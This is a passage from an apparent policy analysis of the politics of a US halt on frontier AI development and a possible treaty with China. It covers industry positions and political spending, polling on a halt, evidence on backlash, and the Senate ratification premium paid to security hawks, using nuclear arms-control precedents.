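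None of this amounted to support for a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean stopping model training or technical progress. In November he went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A verified treaty would answer that objection, but he also cited AI's benefits as a reason not to stop.

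On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The executives promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

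The accord leaves open turning its steps into law later, but it also lets companies argue that a law is unnecessary. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as building a national system of self-government. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. He also said he had not wanted to cooperate much with China, "because we're leading". Voluntary auditing could make a later treaty easier to verify, but it puts little pressure on companies to support one.

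On November 9, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with six countries, including France and Canada. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted voluntary audits at home under the White House accord six weeks earlier, but they did not sign even this mild international text.

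By the start of December, the laboratories were asking for more. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, and Amodei had proposed a law that included a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic.

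### What the companies say and what their money supports

The gap between public statements and political donations is largest at OpenAI. Altman welcomed the September call, but Brockman helped fund the network that spent millions against Bores. The Brockmans gave their own money, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Even so, a senator trying to learn OpenAI's position would have received mixed signals from its two most senior executives.

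Anthropic's spending matches its statements more closely. It has funded groups that want stronger safeguards, and it opposed the ban on state laws when other large developers wanted one. But in both its statements and its spending, Anthropic supports regulated development rather than a halt. Meta signed the White House accord while spending more on lobbying than any other large technology company and financing its own groups in state politics.

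Outsiders cannot trace all the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke the Federal Election Commission's disclosure rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the companies' warnings from the start. In September he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). After Amodei published his plan for legislation, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, shared Sacks's suspicion but objected to the term, because he thought large companies were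 writing the rules themselves and so did not need to capture a regulator.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI companies support regulation and a slowdown partly out of self-interest. Audits and risk assessments take a smaller share of revenue from a large laboratory than from a new competitor. Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, as Karpf pointed out, and it was preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let laboratories do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

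A reasonable answer to Sacks's question, though, is that a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that do not, and the world may be little safer. A laboratory can therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to act first. Companies in many polluting industries have been in this position. The capture theory also fits some rules better than others. Expensive audits for every developer would protect the leaders, but a limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mainly restrain them and give weaker competitors time to catch up.

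AI companies could help ratify a treaty even if their motives were selfish, as companies did with the Kigali Amendment. Their motives matter less for the vote than whether senators trust them enough for an endorsement to help.

Many Republicans currently distrust AI companies' warnings. Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) quotes Representative Brad Knott, who said he was very skeptical of big businesses that want to use big government to suppress competition, and Representative Troy Downing, who noted that executives who feared disaster could stop the work in their own companies. In the same article, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, urged Congress to act soon. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials had also begun to see AI executives as a political liability.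 The US Chamber of Commerce made it politically easier for Republicans to vote for the Kigali Amendment, but a letter from Amodei and Altman supporting an AI treaty might give the same senators a reason to vote against the treaty.

### American companies that use Chinese models

A one-sided halt would cost the laboratories more if their customers could easily switch to Chinese models, and some already have. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

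The best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones. During a US halt that gap would close, and the lower price of the Chinese models would matter more. American laboratories would then lose foreign sales, as CFC makers did after the aerosol ban, but they would also lose customers at home. A treaty that stopped Chinese training too would protect them in both markets.

The laboratories could instead ask for protection from Chinese competition at home. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and Congress could extend such a ban to private companies during a halt without an agreement with Beijing. But the ban would not protect the laboratories' sales in other countries, and it would be hard to enforce against models that companies have already downloaded. Laboratories with large foreign sales would therefore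 still have some reason to want a treaty.

Growing use of Chinese models could also weaken support for a treaty. An American halt would do little harm to a start-up that builds on them, but the start-up would lose its source of better models if China stopped as well. Its interests would then be closer to those of Chinese developers than to OpenAI's.

### How the industry compares with DuPont

The companies that came to support the ozone treaties expected restrictions to last or grow. AI companies have little reason to expect a federal halt while Trump is president, since he has promised not to limit development. They do have reason to expect some regulation, which the hacking incidents and public anger over data centres have made more likely. This may explain why the laboratories are offering their own proposals. The chemical industry changed its position in a similar way in 1986, but so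 far the threat of regulation is only strong enough to make AI companies support mild rules.

They would also need something profitable to sell under the treaty. The laboratories' own proposals meet this condition by letting training continue more slowly. A treaty that stopped frontier training would meet it only if existing models earned enough to satisfy investors. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been telling investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion a year, and it would struggle to defend that figure if its models never improved.

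An AI treaty would impose losses on large, well-organised companies, whereas the users of CFCs were scattered. Nvidia, Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future already employ lobbyists and finance candidates, so they would notice a treaty long before it reached the Senate. Compensation could reduce their opposition, but paying for unused data centres and lost chip orders would cost far more than the benefits Carter offered undecided senators for the Panama Canal treaties.

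Campaigners and AI companies are also further apart than campaigners and CFC producers were in 1987. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while Amodei opposes even a pause. Both sides might accept a treaty that slowed AI development, required inspections, and left the question of a ban for later. Judging by their record in 2026, the leading laboratories would probably support that treaty. It is doubtful that they would support a full halt, even one that bound China.

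## How voters respond to acting alone and acting jointly

Voters are more willing than AI companies to stop advanced AI development, at least in polls. But a poll can measure support for a halt at home whatever other countries do, support for a halt only if rivals join, or support for a treaty once a halt at home is in place. Most pollsters have asked about a halt at home without mentioning other countries. Nobody appears to have asked Americans whether they would support a treaty if their country had already halted.

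### Polls on a halt at home

According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of Americans think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026.

People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered adults four views of what American AI companies should do, including that they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 to choose between pairs of policies, one of which was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's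 until research proves them safe. Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about the Sanders–Casar proposal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven.

| Poll | What people could choose or support | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
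| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% (17% chose no regulation) |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% (66% chose standards) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stopping, slowing down or two other options | 30% (47% chose slowing down) |
| Data for Progress | A pause until rules exist, and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds |
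| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |

About two-thirds of people support a halt when they judge it by itself or against doing nothing, but between a fifth and a third do when they can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples, but this sampling method cannot explain a 42-point drop within one survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

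A halt could therefore be popular when Congress passes it and still be vulnerable later. Opponents could propose replacing it with mandatory standards, which most voters seem to prefer, without having to argue for unregulated AI.

### Polls that mention China

Other pollsters have asked whether Americans would accept limits that might help China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

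*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people object to being careful, and a voter could choose that answer without wanting any company to stop work.

The argument about China changes some voters' minds. America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. Only 4 percent had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits of its own.

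None of these surveys measures how many people would support a halt only if China joined. Someone who accepts stricter rules at the risk of falling behind might still much prefer rules that bind both countries. The surveys also asked about regulation in general, and a halt would threaten the American lead more than most regulation would.

### Polls on joint action

More voters favor international action than oppose it, but their support is harder to interpret. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it. Republican support was 49 percent. China is not an ally, so some of these supporters might reject a treaty with it.

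The closest poll to one on a general AI treaty concerns weapons. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Program for Public Consultation survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, found that 74 percent of Americans want their government to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. The result suggests that international inspection does not put most people off, but such a treaty would not restrict the sale of better commercial AI products, such as chatbots.

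Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 and found that people can want both American leadership and international oversight. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated US leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of those who named an institution chose a multinational or public-private partnership. People who valued American leadership more were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. However, a public-private partnership could be entirely American, and a multinational one could exclude China.

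Some academic surveys combine support for national and international action in one measure. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages answers about banning AI smarter than humans, a global ban on large training data centres and a global ban on sentient AI. The score cannot show whether someone would accept a ban at home that other countries did not adopt.

An earlier experiment did address cooperation with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race. They then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Many people agreed with both, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over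 investment. But the survey took place in 2018, when few Americans had used a capable AI system, and it did not mention a halt.

Researchers could test the effect of a halt directly by randomly assigning people to groups and asking everyone about the same treaty. They could tell one group that the United States had stopped frontier training a year ago while China continued, and another that neither country had stopped. A third group could learn that Congress was about to repeal the halt. If the treaty were most popular among people who expected the halt to last, that would support the coalition hypothesis, but only for opinion in a survey, not for the behaviour of people who had lost money.

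### What climate experiments found

Climate policy poses a similar problem, because one country can pay to cut its emissions while others keep polluting. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied whether people in the United States and 25 other countries wanted their own country's restraint to depend on what other countries did. They found little enthusiasm for burning less fossil fuel if and only if other countries did the same. Most people who wanted cuts wanted them regardless. There was much more support for punishing polluters through economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty.

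Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found a similar result in survey experiments in the United States and India, reported in *How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?* (2015). They varied the information and arguments people received about their country acting alone. Support for acting alone stayed fairly robust, and other countries' inaction did little to reduce it.

In experiments in the United States and China, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) varied what people learned about other countries' failures to meet their commitments under the Paris climate agreement. Learning about these failures had little effect on people's support for their own country's participation. This is encouraging for treaties in general, since the public in both countries seems to tolerate some cheating.

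People do care whether other countries join. In a 2013 experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people to choose between climate agreements with randomly varied terms. People preferred agreements that included more countries and cost less. Other countries' inaction may do little to reduce support for acting alone, even though their participation makes a treaty more attractive. If opinion on AI works the same way, China's refusal to join would not by itself cause support for a unilateral halt to collapse, and its participation would still make a treaty more attractive.

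There is good reason to expect Americans to be less tolerant of acting alone on AI than on climate. Each ton of carbon dioxide the United States avoids emitting reduces warming a little, even if China emits more, and cleaner air benefits people nearby. An American AI halt could instead let China take the lead in a technology with military uses. Acting alone could therefore reduce American power relative to China's, a risk that climate experiments do not test. Those experiments also mostly measure how people react to a described policy, not how they vote after living with its costs.

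### Ordinary opposition and backlash

Ordinary opposition to a halt comes from people who opposed it before it began and continue to oppose it afterwards. Backlash is opposition that the halt itself creates or mobilises, for example when someone who had no view on AI loses a job and starts campaigning for repeal. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from a poll taken after a halt unless they have an earlier poll to compare it with.

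A fall in demand for regulation need not be backlash either. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995, after finding that Americans' demand for more defence spending fell when spending rose. His model can be written as

*R* = *P\** − *P*,

where *P\** is the amount of a policy a person wants, *P* is the amount that exists, and *R* is how much more the person wants. Suppose a voter wants AI restrictions at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. With restrictions at 2, she wants four points more. If a halt raises them to 8, she wants two points less, although her own preference has not changed. Backlash would instead lower *P\** itself, or make people who already wanted less regulation more active.

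Thermostatic shifts can be large. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, after Trump began his crackdown. On AI, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate it, and only 8 percent think it has done too much. A halt would almost certainly reduce that 65 percent, partly because it would satisfy some of those people. Opponents of a treaty would probably present the drop as evidence that the public had turned against AI limits.

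Policies can also weaken their own support over time. Researchers on policy feedback usually study programmes that create their own defenders, but Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described the opposite, self-undermining feedback, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). They identified three ways it can happen:

- Organised groups suffer losses that they did not foresee when the policy passed. Data-centre lenders might accept a short halt and then find that it has no clear end.
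- Politicians exploit voters' tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains. A candidate could blame a halt for layoffs, while its supporters would have to point to a disaster that had not happened.
- New alternatives become available. A halt might be acceptable when regulators have no other way to control dangerous models, but less so once someone proposes a credible testing regime.

The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that the last of these could matter most, because support for a ban falls so far when mandatory standards are the alternative. It might not hurt a treaty that itself offered the milder policy. Voters tired of a full halt could welcome an agreement that let both countries resume some development under inspection.

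### Wind turbines in Ontario and cars in Milan

Two studies measured how voters punished environmental policies that burdened particular people. The first, *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2016), examines Ontario, where a 2009 law encouraged wind power and took away much of local governments' control over where turbines went. Stokes used wind conditions, which influence where companies build, to help separate the effect of turbines from local politics. She found that nearby turbines reduced the governing Liberal Party's vote share by 4 to 10 percentage points in the 2011 provincial election, with effects up to three kilometres away. Voters punished the provincial Liberals, who were responsible for the policy, but not the federal Liberals.

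Wind power had broad support across Ontario, but people living near turbines punished the government much more strongly than supporters rewarded it. The government therefore lost votes where those residents were concentrated.

Milan began to restrict polluting cars in 2019. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone et al., 2024) uses a survey to compare owners of banned cars with owners of similar cars that the rules still allowed. The two groups differed mainly in whether their cars met a technical cutoff, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Owners of banned cars lost a median of €3,750 and were about 13.5 percentage points more likely than the other owners to vote for the Lega, a right-wing party that opposed the ban, in the 2019 European election.

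These car owners seem to have resented paying for the ban, but they did not become more hostile to environmental policy in general. Owners who received compensation from local government were no more likely to switch to the Lega than people whose cars the ban did not affect, although compensated owners may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

Neither study involves a treaty, and both concern policies that affect people who live in a particular place or own a particular thing. They are good evidence that backlash can occur even when most voters like a policy's aims, but much weaker evidence of how many people a halt on AI would anger.

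### Who would notice a halt

A halt on frontier development could leave existing models running, so most people who use AI would lose nothing at first and would miss only future improvements. The immediate losses would fall on laboratory employees whose work stopped, construction workers on cancelled data centres, and towns that had expected the tax revenue. Like the car owners in Milan, these people would know exactly what they had lost and why.

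Shareholders are a much larger group, since about six in ten American adults own shares, many through retirement funds. If AI companies' share prices fell sharply on the day Congress passed a halt, millions of people could connect the law to their losses. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators most fear punishment when voters can notice an effect, trace it to a government decision and identify who supported that decision. A sudden fall in share prices would meet all three conditions, while a medical discovery delayed by five years would probably meet none.

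A halt might be a relief to people near proposed data centres. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, 57 percent chose to ban it and 21 percent to allow it. People in Ontario resented turbines they could see, whereas a halt could prevent unpopular data centres from being built. The relief would be smaller if companies kept building data centres to run existing models.

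The costs might also become more visible over time. If a Chinese company released a clearly better model 12 months into an American halt, people could compare it with what they had at home. Workers who feared that AI would replace them might still prefer the halt. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers, while slightly fewer than half want it to prioritise competing with China. A halt that seemed to protect jobs could keep much of its support even as China caught up.

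### Anger at the halt and support for the treaty

Whether anger at a halt would hurt a treaty depends on what people are angry about. Someone who objects that China is profiting from American restraint has a reason to support a treaty that restrains China too. A construction worker who lost a job on a data centre does not, because a treaty would make the job less likely to come back. Shareholders could support or oppose a treaty, because it would protect American laboratories from Chinese competition but delay the growth they had paid for.

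People who dislike one-sided restraint could also demand something other than a treaty. Tingley and Tomz found much more support for punishing polluters than for matching their behaviour, and 72 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey backed controls on AI exports to adversaries. Voters might respond to Chinese gains during a halt by asking for stricter chip controls or a ban on Chinese models. Such measures could pressure Beijing to negotiate, but they would also let politicians look tough on China without ratifying a treaty.

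Voters may blame the halt on the leader who imposed it. Ontario's voters punished the provincial Liberals but not the federal party, so American voters might distinguish between one president and the next. A president who had ordered an unpopular halt would be a poor advocate for a treaty that made it permanent. A successor could present the same treaty as a way to end an unfair arrangement, especially if it replaced the halt with milder limits on both countries.

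A treaty that merely extended the halt would probably be almost as unpopular as the halt itself, but one that eased the burden on the US and placed one on China might not be. These predictions are based on climate and local politics, because nobody has observed voters living under an AI halt. Compensating workers and towns would help in either case, if the evidence from Milan applies to AI.

### How much voters matter to the Senate

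National majorities matter less for a treaty than for almost any other decision in American politics. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the 17 least populous states elect that many with about 7 percent of the population. Those senators would not all vote together, because the states include both Vermont and Wyoming, but a treaty could still fail with the support of two-thirds of Americans. In 1999, the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty even though around four in five Americans told pollsters that they supported it.

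The voters who matter most are those the 11th most willing Republican senator has to face. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that in battleground Senate races, 55 percent of voters are more concerned than excited about AI and 19 percent are more excited. In safe Republican seats, the voters who matter are mostly primary voters, a small and unusually committed group. Republican voters are less worried about AI than Democrats, but 54 percent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, so a vote for a treaty would not obviously end a senator's career. Much would depend on which leaders endorsed the treaty, since voters trust some politicians more than others to make concessions to a rival.

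How strongly voters feel about a treaty matters as well as whether they support it. Few people choose a senator because of a treaty, and AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. A senator who voted against a popular treaty might lose few votes, but a challenger could easily run advertisements accusing a senator who voted for an unpopular one of surrendering to China. This difference favours the backlash hypothesis even if most voters want a treaty.

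Public opinion would probably have more influence on whether the halt survived until the treaty vote than on the vote itself. All 435 House members and about a third of senators face voters every two years. Shareholders and displaced workers might swing an election against the halt even if they had no strong opinion about the treaty. The new Congress could then repeal or defund the halt, and if it did, the treaty would lose most of its votes in the invented Senate.

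## Security hawks and the price of the last votes

If the industry-aligned members of the invented Senate support the treaty and the security hawks oppose it, the treaty gets 65 votes, two short of the 67 it needs. The president would then have to win over at least two hawks. Some might agree in exchange for the right concessions, but others argue that no concession could make an AI treaty safe.

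### The hawks' argument

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the fullest version of that argument for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy. They write that AI adds to a country's military and economic power, and that the United States leads in the most important areas but can stay ahead only by going as fast as possible. In their view, American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They argue that inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count.

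Dodge and Hochberg think China favours international rules partly because it is behind, and that it would gain if the United States slowed down while Chinese developers secretly sped up. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and cite estimates that this American advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reach a similar conclusion. They welcome talks on AI safety but think binding agreements would never restrain illiberal governments. Monitoring would also require access to models, data and code that countries and companies are unlikely to grant. When a reporter asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he made the point about the lead more bluntly, saying he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays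 the need to check AI development*).

### Replies to the hawks

America's lead over China is large in money and computing power but fairly short in time. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. He added that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Feith (2026), a witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, expected computing power to decide the race and said that China's chips were falling further behind.

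If computing power matters that much, export controls would slow China's progress during an American halt. Dodge and Hochberg also say that Chinese developers use American models to train their own, so a halt would deprive them of newer models to learn from. The United States would still lose its lead eventually, but more slowly.

A treaty that stopped both countries at the same moment would preserve the American lead, as long as China obeyed it. If the United States had already halted on its own, the lead left to preserve would depend partly on how long ago it had stopped. Most of the lead would remain after a month, but after a year the treaty might lock in a tie or a Chinese lead, and hawks could prefer to repeal the halt and try to get ahead again. This is a serious disadvantage of halting first, and it grows the longer negotiations take.

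The historical record on cheating is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that lasted into the 1990s. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the State Department reported that Russia was complying for as long as American inspectors could visit its bases. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty, but better inspection would not have solved that problem because, as they acknowledge, other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond.

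The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is about how people use a model, whereas a halt on frontier development would mainly limit the training of new ones. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, so inspectors would have something to look for. But inspectors checking a data centre might also learn which sites do military work and how quickly a country can mobilise its computers. Governments would restrict access to protect those secrets, leaving doubts about compliance that would lead to demands for more access.

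In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control for similar reasons. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and both sectors depend on it.

Technical evidence cannot establish how much doubt is acceptable. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise keep raising the standard by treating every conceivable way to cheat as proof that verification had failed.

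Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, has a verification problem too. Officials must know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling and Chinese customers who rent restricted chips through cloud services. They could fairly answer that American companies can keep developing AI even when others evade export controls, but not under a treaty that others evade. Weak verification is therefore a stronger objection to a treaty than to export controls.

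### Why hawks count for more than their numbers

Hawks cast some of the 34 votes that can defeat a treaty, and they also influence colleagues who are not hawks. Few senators have time to judge whether cheating on a treaty would be detected, so they rely on members who specialise in defence, who tend to be more hawkish than the rest.

During the 1979 debate on SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons, Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that the subject was so complicated that it "hurts your head", and that senators looked for a colleague they could trust. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz quote him in *The Ratification Premium*, their 2018 study of what presidents give in return for such a colleague's support.

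### The ratification premium

Their model has three American actors: a president who negotiates the treaty, the pivotal senator, and an endorser, who is a senator with expert knowledge. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its promises, and the pivotal senator has to infer it from what the other two do.

All three weigh military strength against other uses of the country's resources. If the United States devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and the rival devotes *f*, the value of the result to each actor is

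*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. A more hawkish person has a higher *g*. As an invented example, suppose both countries spend 0.2. Someone with a *g* of 0.8 would keep American spending at 0.2, while someone with a *g* of 0.45 would prefer to halve it to 0.1, even if the rival cut nothing.

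A president who would make the cuts alone has trouble convincing the pivotal senator that the rival will comply with a treaty. The senator cannot tell whether the president signed because the rival is trustworthy or because the treaty provided an excuse for cuts the president already wanted. A more hawkish president would sign only if the rival was going to comply, so that president's signature reassures the senator.

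A dovish president can propose smaller cuts, risk defeat, or win the endorser's support with a side payment, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. In the model, even a paid endorsement is informative, because an endorser who knew that the rival would cheat would demand much more. The pivotal senator can therefore infer from a modest payment that the treaty is safe.

Partisanship raises the premium in the same way hawkishness does. A senator who benefits from the president's defeat needs a larger concession to give up that benefit. Democratic presidents therefore have to concede more as the parties move apart.

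The model leaves out voters and companies, and few interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties. Kreps and colleagues note that on subjects such as trade, lobbying increases the number of people a president has to offer concessions to and gives legislators other sources of information. An AI treaty would probably attract similar lobbying, so the president would have to make concessions to others as well as the hawks.

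### SALT and New START

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Main concessions at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | Weapons that Nixon already wanted, and a promise about the next treaty |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | None | Defence spending growth of about 4 percent |
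| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | Almost none |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

Richard Nixon conceded little to win approval for SALT I. The military chiefs wanted money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said that the administration had been determined to take such steps anyway. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, objected that the agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment, which called for equal limits in the next treaty. He gave up little at the time by doing so, but the amendment constrained the presidents who negotiated SALT II.

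Jimmy Carter had called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, and he had far more trouble with hawks. Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, and Nunn asked for military spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent and raised that to about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on the treaty. The political scientist Dan Caldwell concluded that the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in August. That is plausible but impossible to check, though Nunn was still complaining about American military weakness in December.

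The treaties signed by George W. Bush and Barack Obama were more alike, so comparing them is more informative. Bush's Moscow Treaty limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and relied on inspections under an older agreement. Obama's New START lowered the limit to 1,550, but by some estimates it required smaller cuts because it counted each bomber as one warhead. It also contained new inspection rules, which gave senators more to examine.

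Obama needed at least nine Republican votes to ratify New START, and many Republicans deferred to Jon Kyl, their second-ranking senator. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. After Republicans gained seats in November, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The administration had about thirty exchanges with Kyl, but he still opposed the treaty. Obama kept his commitments and won the endorsement of another Republican senator, Bob Corker of Tennessee, while former Republican secretaries of state publicly backed the treaty. The Senate approved it with six more votes than it needed.

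Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal. The president's reputation was not the only difference, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and the parties had grown further apart. Obama also agreed that some modernisation was necessary, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession. Two pairs of treaties are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that a president whom hawks distrust can still get a treaty ratified. The concessions can also outlast the treaty. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation of the arsenal continued.

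### "Nixon to China"

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited Beijing in 1972. The saying that only Nixon could go to China means that hawks can make peace more easily because few people suspect them of weakness. Kreps and colleagues argue that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon defeated in 1968, could have gone too, but would have had to make larger concessions to win support at home.

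Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea on the American public in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In their survey experiments, hypothetical hawkish presidents had an advantage over dovish ones when they tried to improve relations with an enemy, whether the effort succeeded or failed. People had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. However, Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks found in their experiments that Americans' stereotypes of the two parties were weaker in foreign policy than in domestic policy, so a president's party may matter less than his or her own record. Both studies measured public opinion, but senators know more than the public and have their own reasons to help or hurt a president.

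By this logic, Trump could win Republican senators' votes for an AI treaty by offering them less in return than a Democrat would have to. But he currently resembles the most hawkish president in the model, who signs no treaty because even the smallest concession the rival would accept is too large for him.

### Whether an earlier halt raises the price

In the model, presidents have a credibility problem if they would accept limits even when the rival did not. A president who had unilaterally halted AI would have shown that willingness, so the pivotal senator could infer little from the president's signature on a treaty about whether China would comply.

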